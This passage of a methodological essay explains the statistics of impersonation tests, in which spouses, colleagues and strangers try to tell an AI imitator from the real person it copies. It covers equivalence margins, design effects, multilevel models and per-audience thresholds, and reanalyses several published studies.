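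In an impersonation test, this mistake makes it easier for the impersonator to pass when the study is small. If four husbands judge one round each, the impersonator can't fail, because even four correct answers give p = 0.125, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

*Equivalence testing* requires positive evidence that judges are close to chance. It comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The tester first sets an *equivalence margin*, the largest departure from chance that everyone agrees in advance to treat as negligible. With a margin of 10 points, the test has to rule out success rates of 60% or more and rates of 40% or less. In practice, the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely between 40% and 60%. (It is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

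The required number of rounds is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 214

The figure of 214 rounds assumes 80% power and judges whose true success rate is exactly 50%. Lakens's table has the same number, since a margin of 10 points is 0.2 standard deviations for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. With 214 rounds, the impersonator passes if judges are right between 98 and 116 times. If their true rate is 53%, still well inside the margin, the chance of passing falls to about 64%. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number of rounds needed, to about 860.

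An equivalence test and an ordinary test together have four possible outcomes. The first three results in this table are invented, and the last is from Wellyanto and colleagues:

| Judges correct | 90% interval | Different from chance? | Within 10 points of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 of 214 | 46% to 57% | Not detectably | Yes |
| 150 of 214 | 65% to 75% | Yes | No |
| 1,060 of 2,000 | 51% to 55% | Yes | Yes |
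| 13 of 20 | 47% to 80% | Not detectably | Not established |

In the third row, judges can tell the impersonator from the target, but too rarely to matter by the standard the testers had agreed on. The last row is inconclusive. Even a 10 to 10 split would have been inconclusive, because its 90% interval runs from about 33% to 67%.

If a tester checks only whether judges do better than 60%, about 155 rounds are enough. But an impersonator that judges choose over the real person 70% of the time would also pass, even though judges can clearly tell the two apart.

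Showing that two groups are equally hard to fool takes even more rounds. According to Lakens's table, you need 429 rounds per group to show that friends' and strangers' accuracy, both near 50%, is within 10 points. Shi and colleagues collected more chats than that in total, but they report only that closeness didn't significantly predict accuracy, which doesn't establish that its effect is negligible.

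### Ten rounds from one judge are not ten judges

Wellyanto and colleagues also ran ten rounds in which the lead author, as interrogator, had to tell one friend from another. He was right five times. The researchers chose not to use these rounds to check their human baseline, because all ten results depend on one person's skill.

The same problem arises, less obviously, whenever judges have several rounds each. A husband who is good at recognising his wife will probably be right in most of his rounds, so after the first few, each additional round reveals less about husbands in general. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, called the *design effect*, for students taught in groups:

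design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of rounds per judge, and ρ is the correlation between two rounds by the same judge. The tester multiplies the number of rounds needed if all were independent by this factor. With ten rounds per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9, so a test that would need 214 independent rounds needs about 407, which takes 41 judges.

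| Claim | Independent rounds | Rounds at ten per judge, ρ = 0.1 | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges beat chance (true rate 65%) | 85 | 162 | 17 |
| Judges are within 10 points of chance (true rate 50%) | 214 | 407 | 41 |
| Two groups differ (55% and 70%) | 163 per group | 310 per group | 31 per group |
| Two groups are within 10 points of each other (both 50%) | 429 per group | 815 per group | 82 per group |

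Nobody has published this correlation for impersonation tests, so 0.1 is an assumption. A correlation of 0.1 means that, near a 50% success rate, judges' true rates typically differ from the group's average by about 16 percentage points, which seems plausible for husbands. In other fields, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, though some are much higher. A tester can't assume zero, because that would mean all judges are equally good, and the test is meant partly to find out whether some judges can tell the AI from the person.

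Ignoring the correlation within clusters makes confidence intervals too narrow and p-values too small. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes this problem in surveys of patients from the same medical practices. In the extreme case, where everyone in a cluster gives the same answer, asking more than one of them adds no information.

Results can also cluster by target, because some people are probably easier to imitate than others. Shi and colleagues report a pass rate of 44% for their best system, with a standard error of 4.8 points, which is what 108 independent chats would give. Each judge had only about one chat with this system, so repeated judges aren't a serious problem here. But the chats involved just 12 targets, with about nine chats each. If chats about the same target have a correlation of 0.1, the 95% interval widens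 from 35–54% to about 32–57%. For the real people, whom judges accepted 71% of the time, it widens from 65–76% to about 61–80%.

### One spouse per target

The correction takes the most work when the judges are spouses. Maria has one husband, so a test with 41 spouses needs 41 targets and 41 impersonators, while a test with 41 strangers can use Maria as its only target.

The main burden is recruiting and testing people, not computing. Each of the 41 targets has to hand over a message archive, get permission from the people in it and take part in the test. At ten minutes a round, 407 live rounds add up to about 68 hours of chat. By comparison, Shi and colleagues say that training one of their small models cost less than $5. Using both partners as judges cuts the number of couples to 21, but the tester then has to allow for a correlation between the two partners' results as well.

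Even 41 strangers, if they all judge only Maria, can show only that strangers can't tell the impersonator from her. Another target might be much harder to imitate. To compare strangers with spouses, the tester should have each stranger judge several of the 41 targets.

Colleagues fall in between. If Maria has 15 suitable colleagues, three targets like her supply 45 judges, more than enough by the calculation above. But a claim about colleagues in general would still be based on only three targets. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, show that as participants are added to such a test, its power approaches a maximum below 100%. That maximum depends on the sample of stimuli, which here means the targets and their texts, and can be low.

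Suppose colleagues' success rates vary between targets with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even with an unlimited number of colleagues, the 95% interval for the average target would typically be about ±25 points with three targets, ±6 with twelve and ±3 with 41. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends that replications use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more of them. Repeating the test of the AI author with twenty new friends of the same man would not show whether the result holds for other targets.

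### Twelve judges and a very small p-value

Dependence also affects the p-values Guo and colleagues report, which are about 0.00000005 for the strangers' preference for an imitation and 0.006 for the friends' preference for the real replies. All the rankings came from just five strangers and seven friends, who all judged the same volunteer.

The researchers don't state how many rankings each test used. The win rates and p-values they report for the friends' other comparisons imply between 230 and 300, or about 40 per friend. With 40 rankings per friend and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 4.9. This raises the friends' p-value from 0.006 to about 0.13, which is no longer significant. The strangers' result remains significant, with a p-value of about 0.01 or 0.02, depending on how many rankings each stranger made. Even these corrected p-values are somewhat too low, because the method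 works poorly with so few judges.

A cruder check counts each judge once, by whether that judge preferred the real replies or the imitations overall. If judges were equally likely to prefer either, the chance that all five strangers would prefer the imitations would be 1 in 32 (p ≈ 0.03), and the chance that all seven friends would prefer the real replies would be 1 in 128 (p ≈ 0.008). More rankings per judge make each judge's preference clearer, but five strangers are still a small sample.

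The findings may still be right, but the friends' preference for the real replies over the best imitation is much less certain than 0.006 suggests. Publishing each judge's results separately would resolve some of this uncertainty without further testing.

### Separating judges, targets and texts

Instead of multiplying by a single design effect, a tester can use a *multilevel model*, which estimates how much judges, targets and texts each vary. For a forced choice, it could look like this:

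z(chance of a correct answer) = group average + judge + target + text

Here z is the conversion used earlier for d′. The last three terms are adjustments for the judge, target and text, and each averages zero over the whole population. Suppose the average for husbands is 0.5, or 69% correct. If Maria's husband is slightly better than most (+0.2) but Maria is easy to imitate (−0.4), his expected score is 0.3, or 62%. Multiplying the group average by √2 gives d′ for husbands with a typical target.

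If each husband judges only his own wife, a low score could mean that he is a poor judge or that she is easy to imitate, and the model cannot separate the two. When strangers judge the same 41 wives, their scores help show which wives are easy to imitate.

Multilevel models also use *partial pooling*, which combines each judge's results with the group's. Suppose Maria's husband is right in 9 of 10 rounds, while husbands average 65%. Ten rounds are few, so part of his lead is probably luck. With a correlation of 0.1 between a judge's rounds, partial pooling estimates his true rate at about 78%. If he had been right in 36 of 40 rounds, also 90%, the estimate would be about 85%.

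This makes estimates for individual couples less erratic, but the model also has to estimate how much husbands differ, and four husbands are too few to do that reliably. The model also pulls the estimate for an exceptional husband towards the average, so a tester should publish the raw scores too.

Testers can plan such studies with Westfall and colleagues' online calculator. According to *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, users enter the expected effect and the share of the variation from each source. In the paper's worked example, differences between participants account for 29% of the variation, differences between items for 6%, and unexplained variation for almost all the rest. Someone would first have to estimate these shares for impersonation tests in a pilot study.

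Radiologists face a similar problem when they compare two kinds of scan, because doctors differ in skill and patients differ in how visible their disease is. They therefore calculate the required numbers of doctors and patients together, as *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes. An impersonation tester should likewise plan the numbers of judges, targets and texts together.

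### More rounds or more judges?

The design effect limits what extra rounds can do. This table gives the number of judges needed to show that a group is within 10 points of chance:

| Rounds per judge | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| 5 | 52 | 60 | 78 |
| 10 | 32 | 41 | 60 |
| 20 | 21 | 32 | 52 |
| 40 | 16 | 27 | 48 |
| No limit | 11 | 22 | 43 |

Increasing the rounds per judge from one to ten greatly reduces the number of judges needed, but going from 20 to 40 reduces it by only a few and doubles the work for each couple. If the correlation is 0.1, the test needs at least 22 spouses, however many rounds each one judges.

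Experimenters in other fields disagree about this trade-off. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* (2018) notes that social psychologists typically give many participants a few trials each, while perception researchers give a few participants very many. *How Many Participants?* supports the first approach with simulations based on reaction times from more than 400 people. For a fixed total number of trials, statistical power was usually highest when the trials were spread over many participants, and rose steeply between about 10 and 30 participants.

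*Power Contours* shows that if an effect goes in the same direction for everyone, power can stay almost constant as researchers replace participants with trials. If nearly all husbands can recognise their wives' messages at least a little, a few husbands with many rounds each could show it, but the tester needs more husbands if some can and others can't. Nobody knows yet which is true, so recruiting another couple is safer than adding another hour for the couples already in the study.

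More rounds also tire the judges. In a long session, the tester can schedule breaks and include a few messages from an obviously different person, which an attentive judge should reject. The tester can also compare the first half of the rounds with the second to check for fatigue or learning. Before the test begins, the tester should set a rule for excluding tired judges, to avoid the temptation to exclude those who gave inconvenient answers.

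### Pooling studies or claiming less

A single laboratory may struggle to find 41 couples who will share their messages, but six laboratories could find seven each. Lakens notes that narrow equivalence margins usually require combining studies. The laboratories would need to agree beforehand on the question, the format, the kind of texts, the margin and how to build the impersonators. The text studies published so far can't simply be combined, because the judges in each had a different task.

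Laboratories will still differ in whom they recruit and how carefully they run the sessions, so the statistical model should include a term for the laboratory as well. The laboratories also need to finish at about the same time. If one tests its couples a year after the others and uses a newer AI model, a difference in its results could come from the couples or from the AI model.

A tester who can't join such a project can make a smaller claim. Testing only whether Maria's husband can recognise Maria requires no other judges. His rounds can count as independent as long as his ability stays the same, so 214 rounds could show that he is within 10 points of chance. That many ten-minute chats would take almost 36 hours. Judging pairs of short messages, at 20 seconds per pair, would take a little over an hour, but Maria would have to write 214 messages and her husband couldn't ask her anything.

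Testers who report several couples this way need to watch for chance results. If 20 husbands are all guessing and the tester checks each one separately at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to do better or worse than guessing. The tester can check such a result by giving that husband a second session with new messages.

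## How should results be reported as thresholds for each audience?

An impersonator reaches the audience threshold for a familiarity group if judges from that group pick the target at a rate within the equivalence margin of chance. With two candidates and a margin of 10 percentage points, the group must pick the target between 40% and 60% of the time in the long run. Testers can claim that an impersonator has reached the threshold only if their results pass an equivalence test.

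As an impersonator becomes more convincing, it could enter the range at 60% and leave it at 40%, once judges clearly prefer it to the target.

### Which groups, or how much?

Testers can state a threshold in two forms, depending on what they hold fixed. An *audience list* fixes the system and names the groups that cannot tell it from the target. A bank that has found a particular impersonation tool would want to know whether the tool fools only strangers or also customers' relatives.

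A *resource threshold* is the amount of some resource, such as 9,000 of Maria's messages, that the impersonator needs to pass as her with a given group of judges. Maria would find this more useful if she were deciding how much of her archive to let an assistant read.

Model capability is harder to quantify than the number of messages. General test scores predict imitation poorly, as o1's results in the study by Shi and colleagues showed. Until someone finds a score that predicts it well, testers should name the models they tried and give their release dates.

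More messages help the impersonator, but a longer chat helps the judges, so the threshold for conversation time is the longest chat in which the group still can't tell the AI from the person. An example is "Colleagues can't tell for the first five minutes." Testers should count messages as well as minutes. The three-minute chats run by Shi and colleagues had about six messages each, while games in the AI study by Wellyanto and colleagues, most of which lasted ten minutes, averaged 43.

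### Accuracy falling towards chance

To find a resource threshold, a tester measures the same group at several amounts and draws the judges' accuracy as a curve. These invented figures are points on three such curves. They show how often each group picks the target as the impersonator gets more of the target's messages:

| Messages from the target | Strangers | Colleagues | Spouses |
|---|---|---|---|
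| 100 | 66% | 84% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 69% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 60% | 66% |
| 100,000 | 52% | 55% | 58% |

The curves start far apart, but all fall towards 50% because d′ halves with every tenfold increase in messages in this example. They cross 60% at about 550 messages for strangers, 9,000 for colleagues and 55,000 for spouses.

With real data, a tester who has tried only 1,000 and 10,000 messages may be able to say only that the crossing for spouses is above 10,000. The crossing is also only an estimate. To claim the threshold at a given amount, the tester needs the whole confidence interval to be inside the range at that amount, which usually takes more messages than the crossing itself.

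Shi and colleagues come closest to providing a real curve, having trained the same small model on different amounts of each target's messages. Their published pass rates imply that acquaintances choosing between the target and the model would have picked the target about 80% of the time with 500 training examples, 74% with 4,000 and 68% with all the usable messages. The last point has no exact position on the curve because the number of messages used varied by target, up to a cap.

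The number of examples needed to bring acquaintances within 10 points of chance is uncertain. If d′ kept falling as it did between 500 and 4,000 examples, they would reach that threshold at about 260,000. But the fall between those two amounts was not measured precisely, and the data are roughly compatible with a threshold at 25,000 examples or with no threshold at all. The researchers found that ratings of how human the model seemed followed a power law in the amount of data, so each further gain would take a much larger archive.

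A curve also needs a point for the system with no messages. Wellyanto and colleagues had ten years of messages but never tested their system without them, and they concede that a version with only a prompt might have done almost as well. Their result therefore doesn't show how much ten years of messages would improve an impersonation.

More data may not help either. Guo and colleagues gave their best system between one and ten years of a volunteer's message history. Its replies became more like the volunteer's real ones up to about eight years, then levelled off and got slightly worse, perhaps because old messages reflect how someone used to write. The study compared wording automatically, so nobody knows whether the friends would have noticed. But if judges' accuracy can rise again as the archive grows, a tester should report results for every amount tested, not only the first at which the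 impersonator passed.

### Ten Likes for a colleague, 300 for a spouse

Personality researchers have already reported a result as one threshold per relationship. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared computer models with people who knew the person being judged. The models predicted personality from Facebook Likes, the pages and topics a person has marked as liked. The data came from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-question personality test. The models' predictions correlated 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, while ratings by the volunteers' Facebook friends correlated 0.49.

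The University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection* gives the number of Likes the computer needed to be more accurate than each kind of human judge:

| Human judge | Likes needed |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or housemate | 70 |
| Parent or sibling | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

The average user had about 227 Likes, enough for the computer to beat a parent or sibling but not a spouse. Most readers will find that comparison much easier to understand than a correlation of 0.56, which is a good reason to report results the same way.

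The comparison has weaknesses that an impersonation tester should avoid. The accuracy figures for colleagues, relatives and spouses came from an earlier meta-analysis by Connelly and Ones, so those judges had rated different people. The volunteers' friends used a questionnaire with only 10 questions. The computer needed far more than ten Likes in total, because it had first learned from thousands of other users what a Like tends to mean.

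More importantly, judging Maria's personality is a different task from impersonating her. Her husband competes with the computer in the Likes study, but he would be the judge in an impersonation test. A computer with 300 of Maria's Likes may predict her questionnaire scores better than he can, but the study didn't test whether it could write something he would believe she wrote. The scores also cover only five broad traits. Many people have roughly the same five scores, and the scores don't include personal details such as what Maria calls her brother.

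Work on AI imitation supports this distinction. Wellyanto and colleagues included the author's personality scores in their system's instructions but thought they were the least useful part for fine control. The scores mostly offset the model's habitual politeness. They also cite *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, in which Peng and colleagues (2026) gave AI models more than 500 of each participant's questionnaire answers. Across 164 outcomes, the models' responses had a correlation of only 0.20 with the participants' own.

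The two kinds of study also need different graphs. The Likes study has one rising curve for the computer and a horizontal line for each kind of human judge. An impersonation study has a falling curve for each group of judges and a single horizontal band around chance, which all the curves may eventually enter.

### Three standards for passing

Wellyanto and colleagues point out that beating a human impersonator, beating the target and being indistinguishable from the target are different claims. An impersonator can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose that human impersonators win 30% of their rounds against the real Maria, and that the margin is 10 points. These would be the verdicts for an AI with various long-run success rates against her:

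| Judges choose the AI over Maria | Better than human impersonators? | Preferred to Maria? | Indistinguishable from Maria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | No | No |
| 35% | Yes | No | No |
| 45% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 55% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 75% | Yes | Yes | No |

Turing's original criterion was whether the AI beats human impersonators. Meeting it supports the claim that AI adds to a danger people already face, since a fraudster could otherwise hire a mimic or do the imitation himself. But judges may still be able to spot the AI, because the human mimics may be terrible. The tester should therefore report who the mimics were and how well they knew the target.

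When Wellyanto and colleagues tested their AI against the author's friends, both players were impersonating the author, so the AI's 7 wins in 10 don't measure how often either would beat the author. Testers can avoid this problem by comparing how often each kind of impersonator beats the real person.

If judges prefer the AI to the target, that result supports a different claim, that the real person could lose a dispute with the AI. If an impostor takes over Maria's account and both the impostor and Maria write to a friend for help, the friend has to decide which one is Maria. Strangers might well choose wrongly, because strangers in the study by Guo and colleagues ranked one system's replies above the volunteer's own.

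Indistinguishability is the right standard for an audience threshold. It supports the claim that a group can't rely on its own judgement to tell the AI from Maria. It doesn't depend on how good the human mimics are, and a caricature that judges find more like Maria than Maria herself won't pass.

To estimate the chance that a fraud will work, the tester needs a test in which each judge talks to one partner and isn't warned that it may be an impostor. The report should give the rate at which judges accept the AI next to the rate at which they accept the real person. None of the three standards gives this estimate, because a fraud victim usually hears from one sender, without warning, and never sees the real person's reply alongside.

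The AI won 7 of 20 times against the author, which is not enough to show whether it meets any of the three standards. The 95% interval for its success rate is 18% to 57%, so the true rate could be above or below the 43% that human impersonators achieved, above or below 50%, and inside or outside a 10-point margin.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Percentages from different test formats become comparable once the tester converts them to d′. The earlier formulas cover one partner and two candidates. With *k* candidates, the relation is:

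share correct = ∫ Φ(x)^(*k*−1) φ(x − d′) dx

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The formula gives the chance that the target makes a stronger impression than all *k* − 1 imitations. It can't be solved for d′ directly, so a computer has to try values until one fits.

Acquaintances in Shi and colleagues' study accepted real people 70.5% of the time and the best AI system 44.4% of the time, which gives a d′ of 0.68. To predict how often they would pick the target in a choice between two candidates, we divide d′ by √2 to get 0.48, and Φ(0.48) is 68%. If the same acquaintances had faced the target and the AI together, they should have picked the AI about 32% of the time.

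The table below converts three studies in this way. The 95% intervals treat chats and judges as independent, and so are somewhat too narrow.

| Judges | Published result | d′ | AI's share of two-way choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett experts (Schwitzgebel and colleagues) | 51% correct among five | 1.0 | 23% (17% to 29%) |
| Blog readers (same study) | 48% correct among five | 1.0 | 25% (23% to 27%) |
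| Online participants (same study) | 24% correct among five | 0.2 | 45% (40% to 51%) |
| Acquaintances (Shi and colleagues) | AI accepted 44%, real person 71% | 0.7 | 32% (25% to 39%) |
| Friends (Wellyanto and colleagues) | AI chosen in 7 of 20 | 0.5 | 35% (18% to 57%) |

The similar results from the two studies, 32% for acquaintances and 35% for friends, only weakly support each other, mainly because the interval around 35% is so wide that almost any result would have agreed with it. Shi and colleagues tested eight systems, and the converted results for six of them fall between 18% and 57%. One of those six is Claude, at 20%, which was more like the system the author's friends faced in that it needed no extra training.

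The studies also differ in chat length, the number of targets, the question judges answered and whether judges knew about the AI. Some of these differences should have helped the AI and others hurt it, so the two figures could match because the effects happened to cancel out.

The conversion also relies on the simple theory of equal bell curves. With five candidates, it assumes that the four imitations make independent impressions on a judge, which is doubtful if they come from the same model and share its habits. Testers should publish the original percentages alongside the converted ones.

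Margins also need converting between test formats. A margin of ten points above chance in a two-way choice corresponds to a d′ of 0.36. With five candidates, the same d′ gives 29% correct, which is 9 points above chance. In a one-partner test where judges accept the real person 71% of the time, they would have to accept the impersonator at least 57% of the time to meet the same margin. The best system for acquaintances reached 44%.

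By this measure, only the online participants in the table would meet a 10-point margin. Their 90% interval converts to between 50% and 59% correct in a two-way choice. A modest audience list for the Dennett model would therefore include only this group, most of whom had never heard of him, and leave out the experts and the blog readers. Even including this group requires caveats, because the participants were looking for a human philosopher rather than for Dennett, there were only ten questions, and the researchers hadn't set a margin in advance.

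### Are closer judges always harder to fool?

An audience list would be simpler if closer judges were always harder to fool. A system that passed with spouses would also pass with colleagues and strangers, so nobody would need to test those two groups. Wellyanto and colleagues seem to accept this premise when they write that "the most discerning judges are the ones closest to the person".

The 20 rounds between the author and the AI don't establish a link between closeness and the interrogator's choice. The correlation was 0.11, but with so few rounds, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.53.

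The Dennett study is a better test because it had more judges. The experts scored about 3 points higher than the blog readers, and the 95% interval for this difference runs from 6 points lower to 11 points higher. The experts may have had an advantage that the study was too small to detect, but it can't have been large.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, results followed the expected order when judges were grouped by texting frequency, but not when they were grouped by closeness to the target. A tester who had recorded only closeness would have concluded that knowing the target made no difference.

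People who know the target tend to be harder to fool than people who don't, as Guo and colleagues found when friends and strangers ranked the same replies. But nobody has shown that, among people who know the target, the closest are the hardest to fool. A result for colleagues therefore can't be used in place of one for spouses, or vice versa.

If the expected order fails, the tester should keep the results as they are. It would be wrong to merge the groups that are out of order, or to summarise the system as passing "up to colleagues". These steps would help readers instead:

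1. Give the difference between the two groups with its confidence interval, since an apparent reversal may be noise.
2. State the order that the testers predicted beforehand. Schwitzgebel and colleagues predicted that experts would beat the online participants, which they did, but made no prediction about blog readers.
3. Show the results again by texting frequency, years of acquaintance and skill at spotting AI, in case one of these explains the reversal.
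4. Base any overall claim of safety or danger on a named group. "Nobody can tell" requires a pass with the most accurate group, even if that turns out to be colleagues.

The order in which audiences are fooled can also change with the number of messages the impersonator has. Suppose Maria gives it her family chats first and her work messages later. At 10,000 messages, it may write well enough to fool her husband but still get her office style wrong, so Tom catches it. At 100,000 messages, it may fool Tom, but her husband may now catch it because he has had time to ask about things she never wrote down. The two curves cross, so the tester has to report the order at each number of messages.

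### A model report

This invented example covers 41 targets. For each target, the tester recruited a spouse, a colleague and a stranger, who each judged ten rounds between the target and the AI. The intervals allow for a correlation of 0.1 between rounds by the same judge.

| Group | Target chosen | 90% interval | d′ | Within 10 points of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 213 of 410 (52%) | 46% to 58% | 0.07 | Yes |
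| Colleagues | 238 of 410 (58%) | 53% to 64% | 0.29 | Not established |
| Spouses | 295 of 410 (72%) | 67% to 77% | 0.82 | No |

The impersonator has reached the threshold for strangers and clearly hasn't for spouses. Colleagues can tell the difference at least a little, since their interval excludes 50%. But their true rate could be above or below 60%, so the data don't support either "yes" or "no" for them.

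Spouses beat colleagues by 14 points (95% interval 5 to 23), so the expected order holds between those two groups. Colleagues beat strangers by only 6 points (95% interval −3 to 15). Because that interval includes zero, the tester shouldn't describe the results as a steady rise from strangers to spouses.

The same table could mean quite different things under different conditions, so these belong beside it:

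| Condition | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Medium | Typed chat, with no voice, pictures or caller's number |
| Length | Ten minutes per round, with a median of 40 messages in all |
| Warning | Judges knew that one of the two candidates was an AI |
| Question rules | Any question allowed, including shared memories |
| Data used | 30,000 messages per target from 2021 to 2026, all with the correspondents' permission; model trained on all of them |
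| Model and date | Name and exact version of the model; built in August 2026, tested in September 2026 |

The tester should also state how the study measured familiarity and which of the three standards "pass" refers to. Anyone claiming that the AI beats human impersonators also needs results for those impersonators from the same judges.

Reports should describe "data used" more carefully than they usually do, giving both the size of the archive and the amount the model saw at once. Otherwise, readers may assume that every reply drew on the whole archive. The system built by Wellyanto and colleagues looked up only 50 short passages from the author's ten-year archive of messages before each reply. These made up about 25,000 of the 31,000 *tokens*, or pieces of text, in a typical prompt. The author's autobiography took up another 3,300, and his personality scores about 400.

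The date of a result matters because the target changes as well as the model. Wellyanto and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of one generation of models and note that people's slang changes over time. If Maria stops signing off with "cheers" next year, an impersonator trained on her old messages will keep using it. Her colleagues may then start to catch the same unchanged system that fooled them in September 2026.
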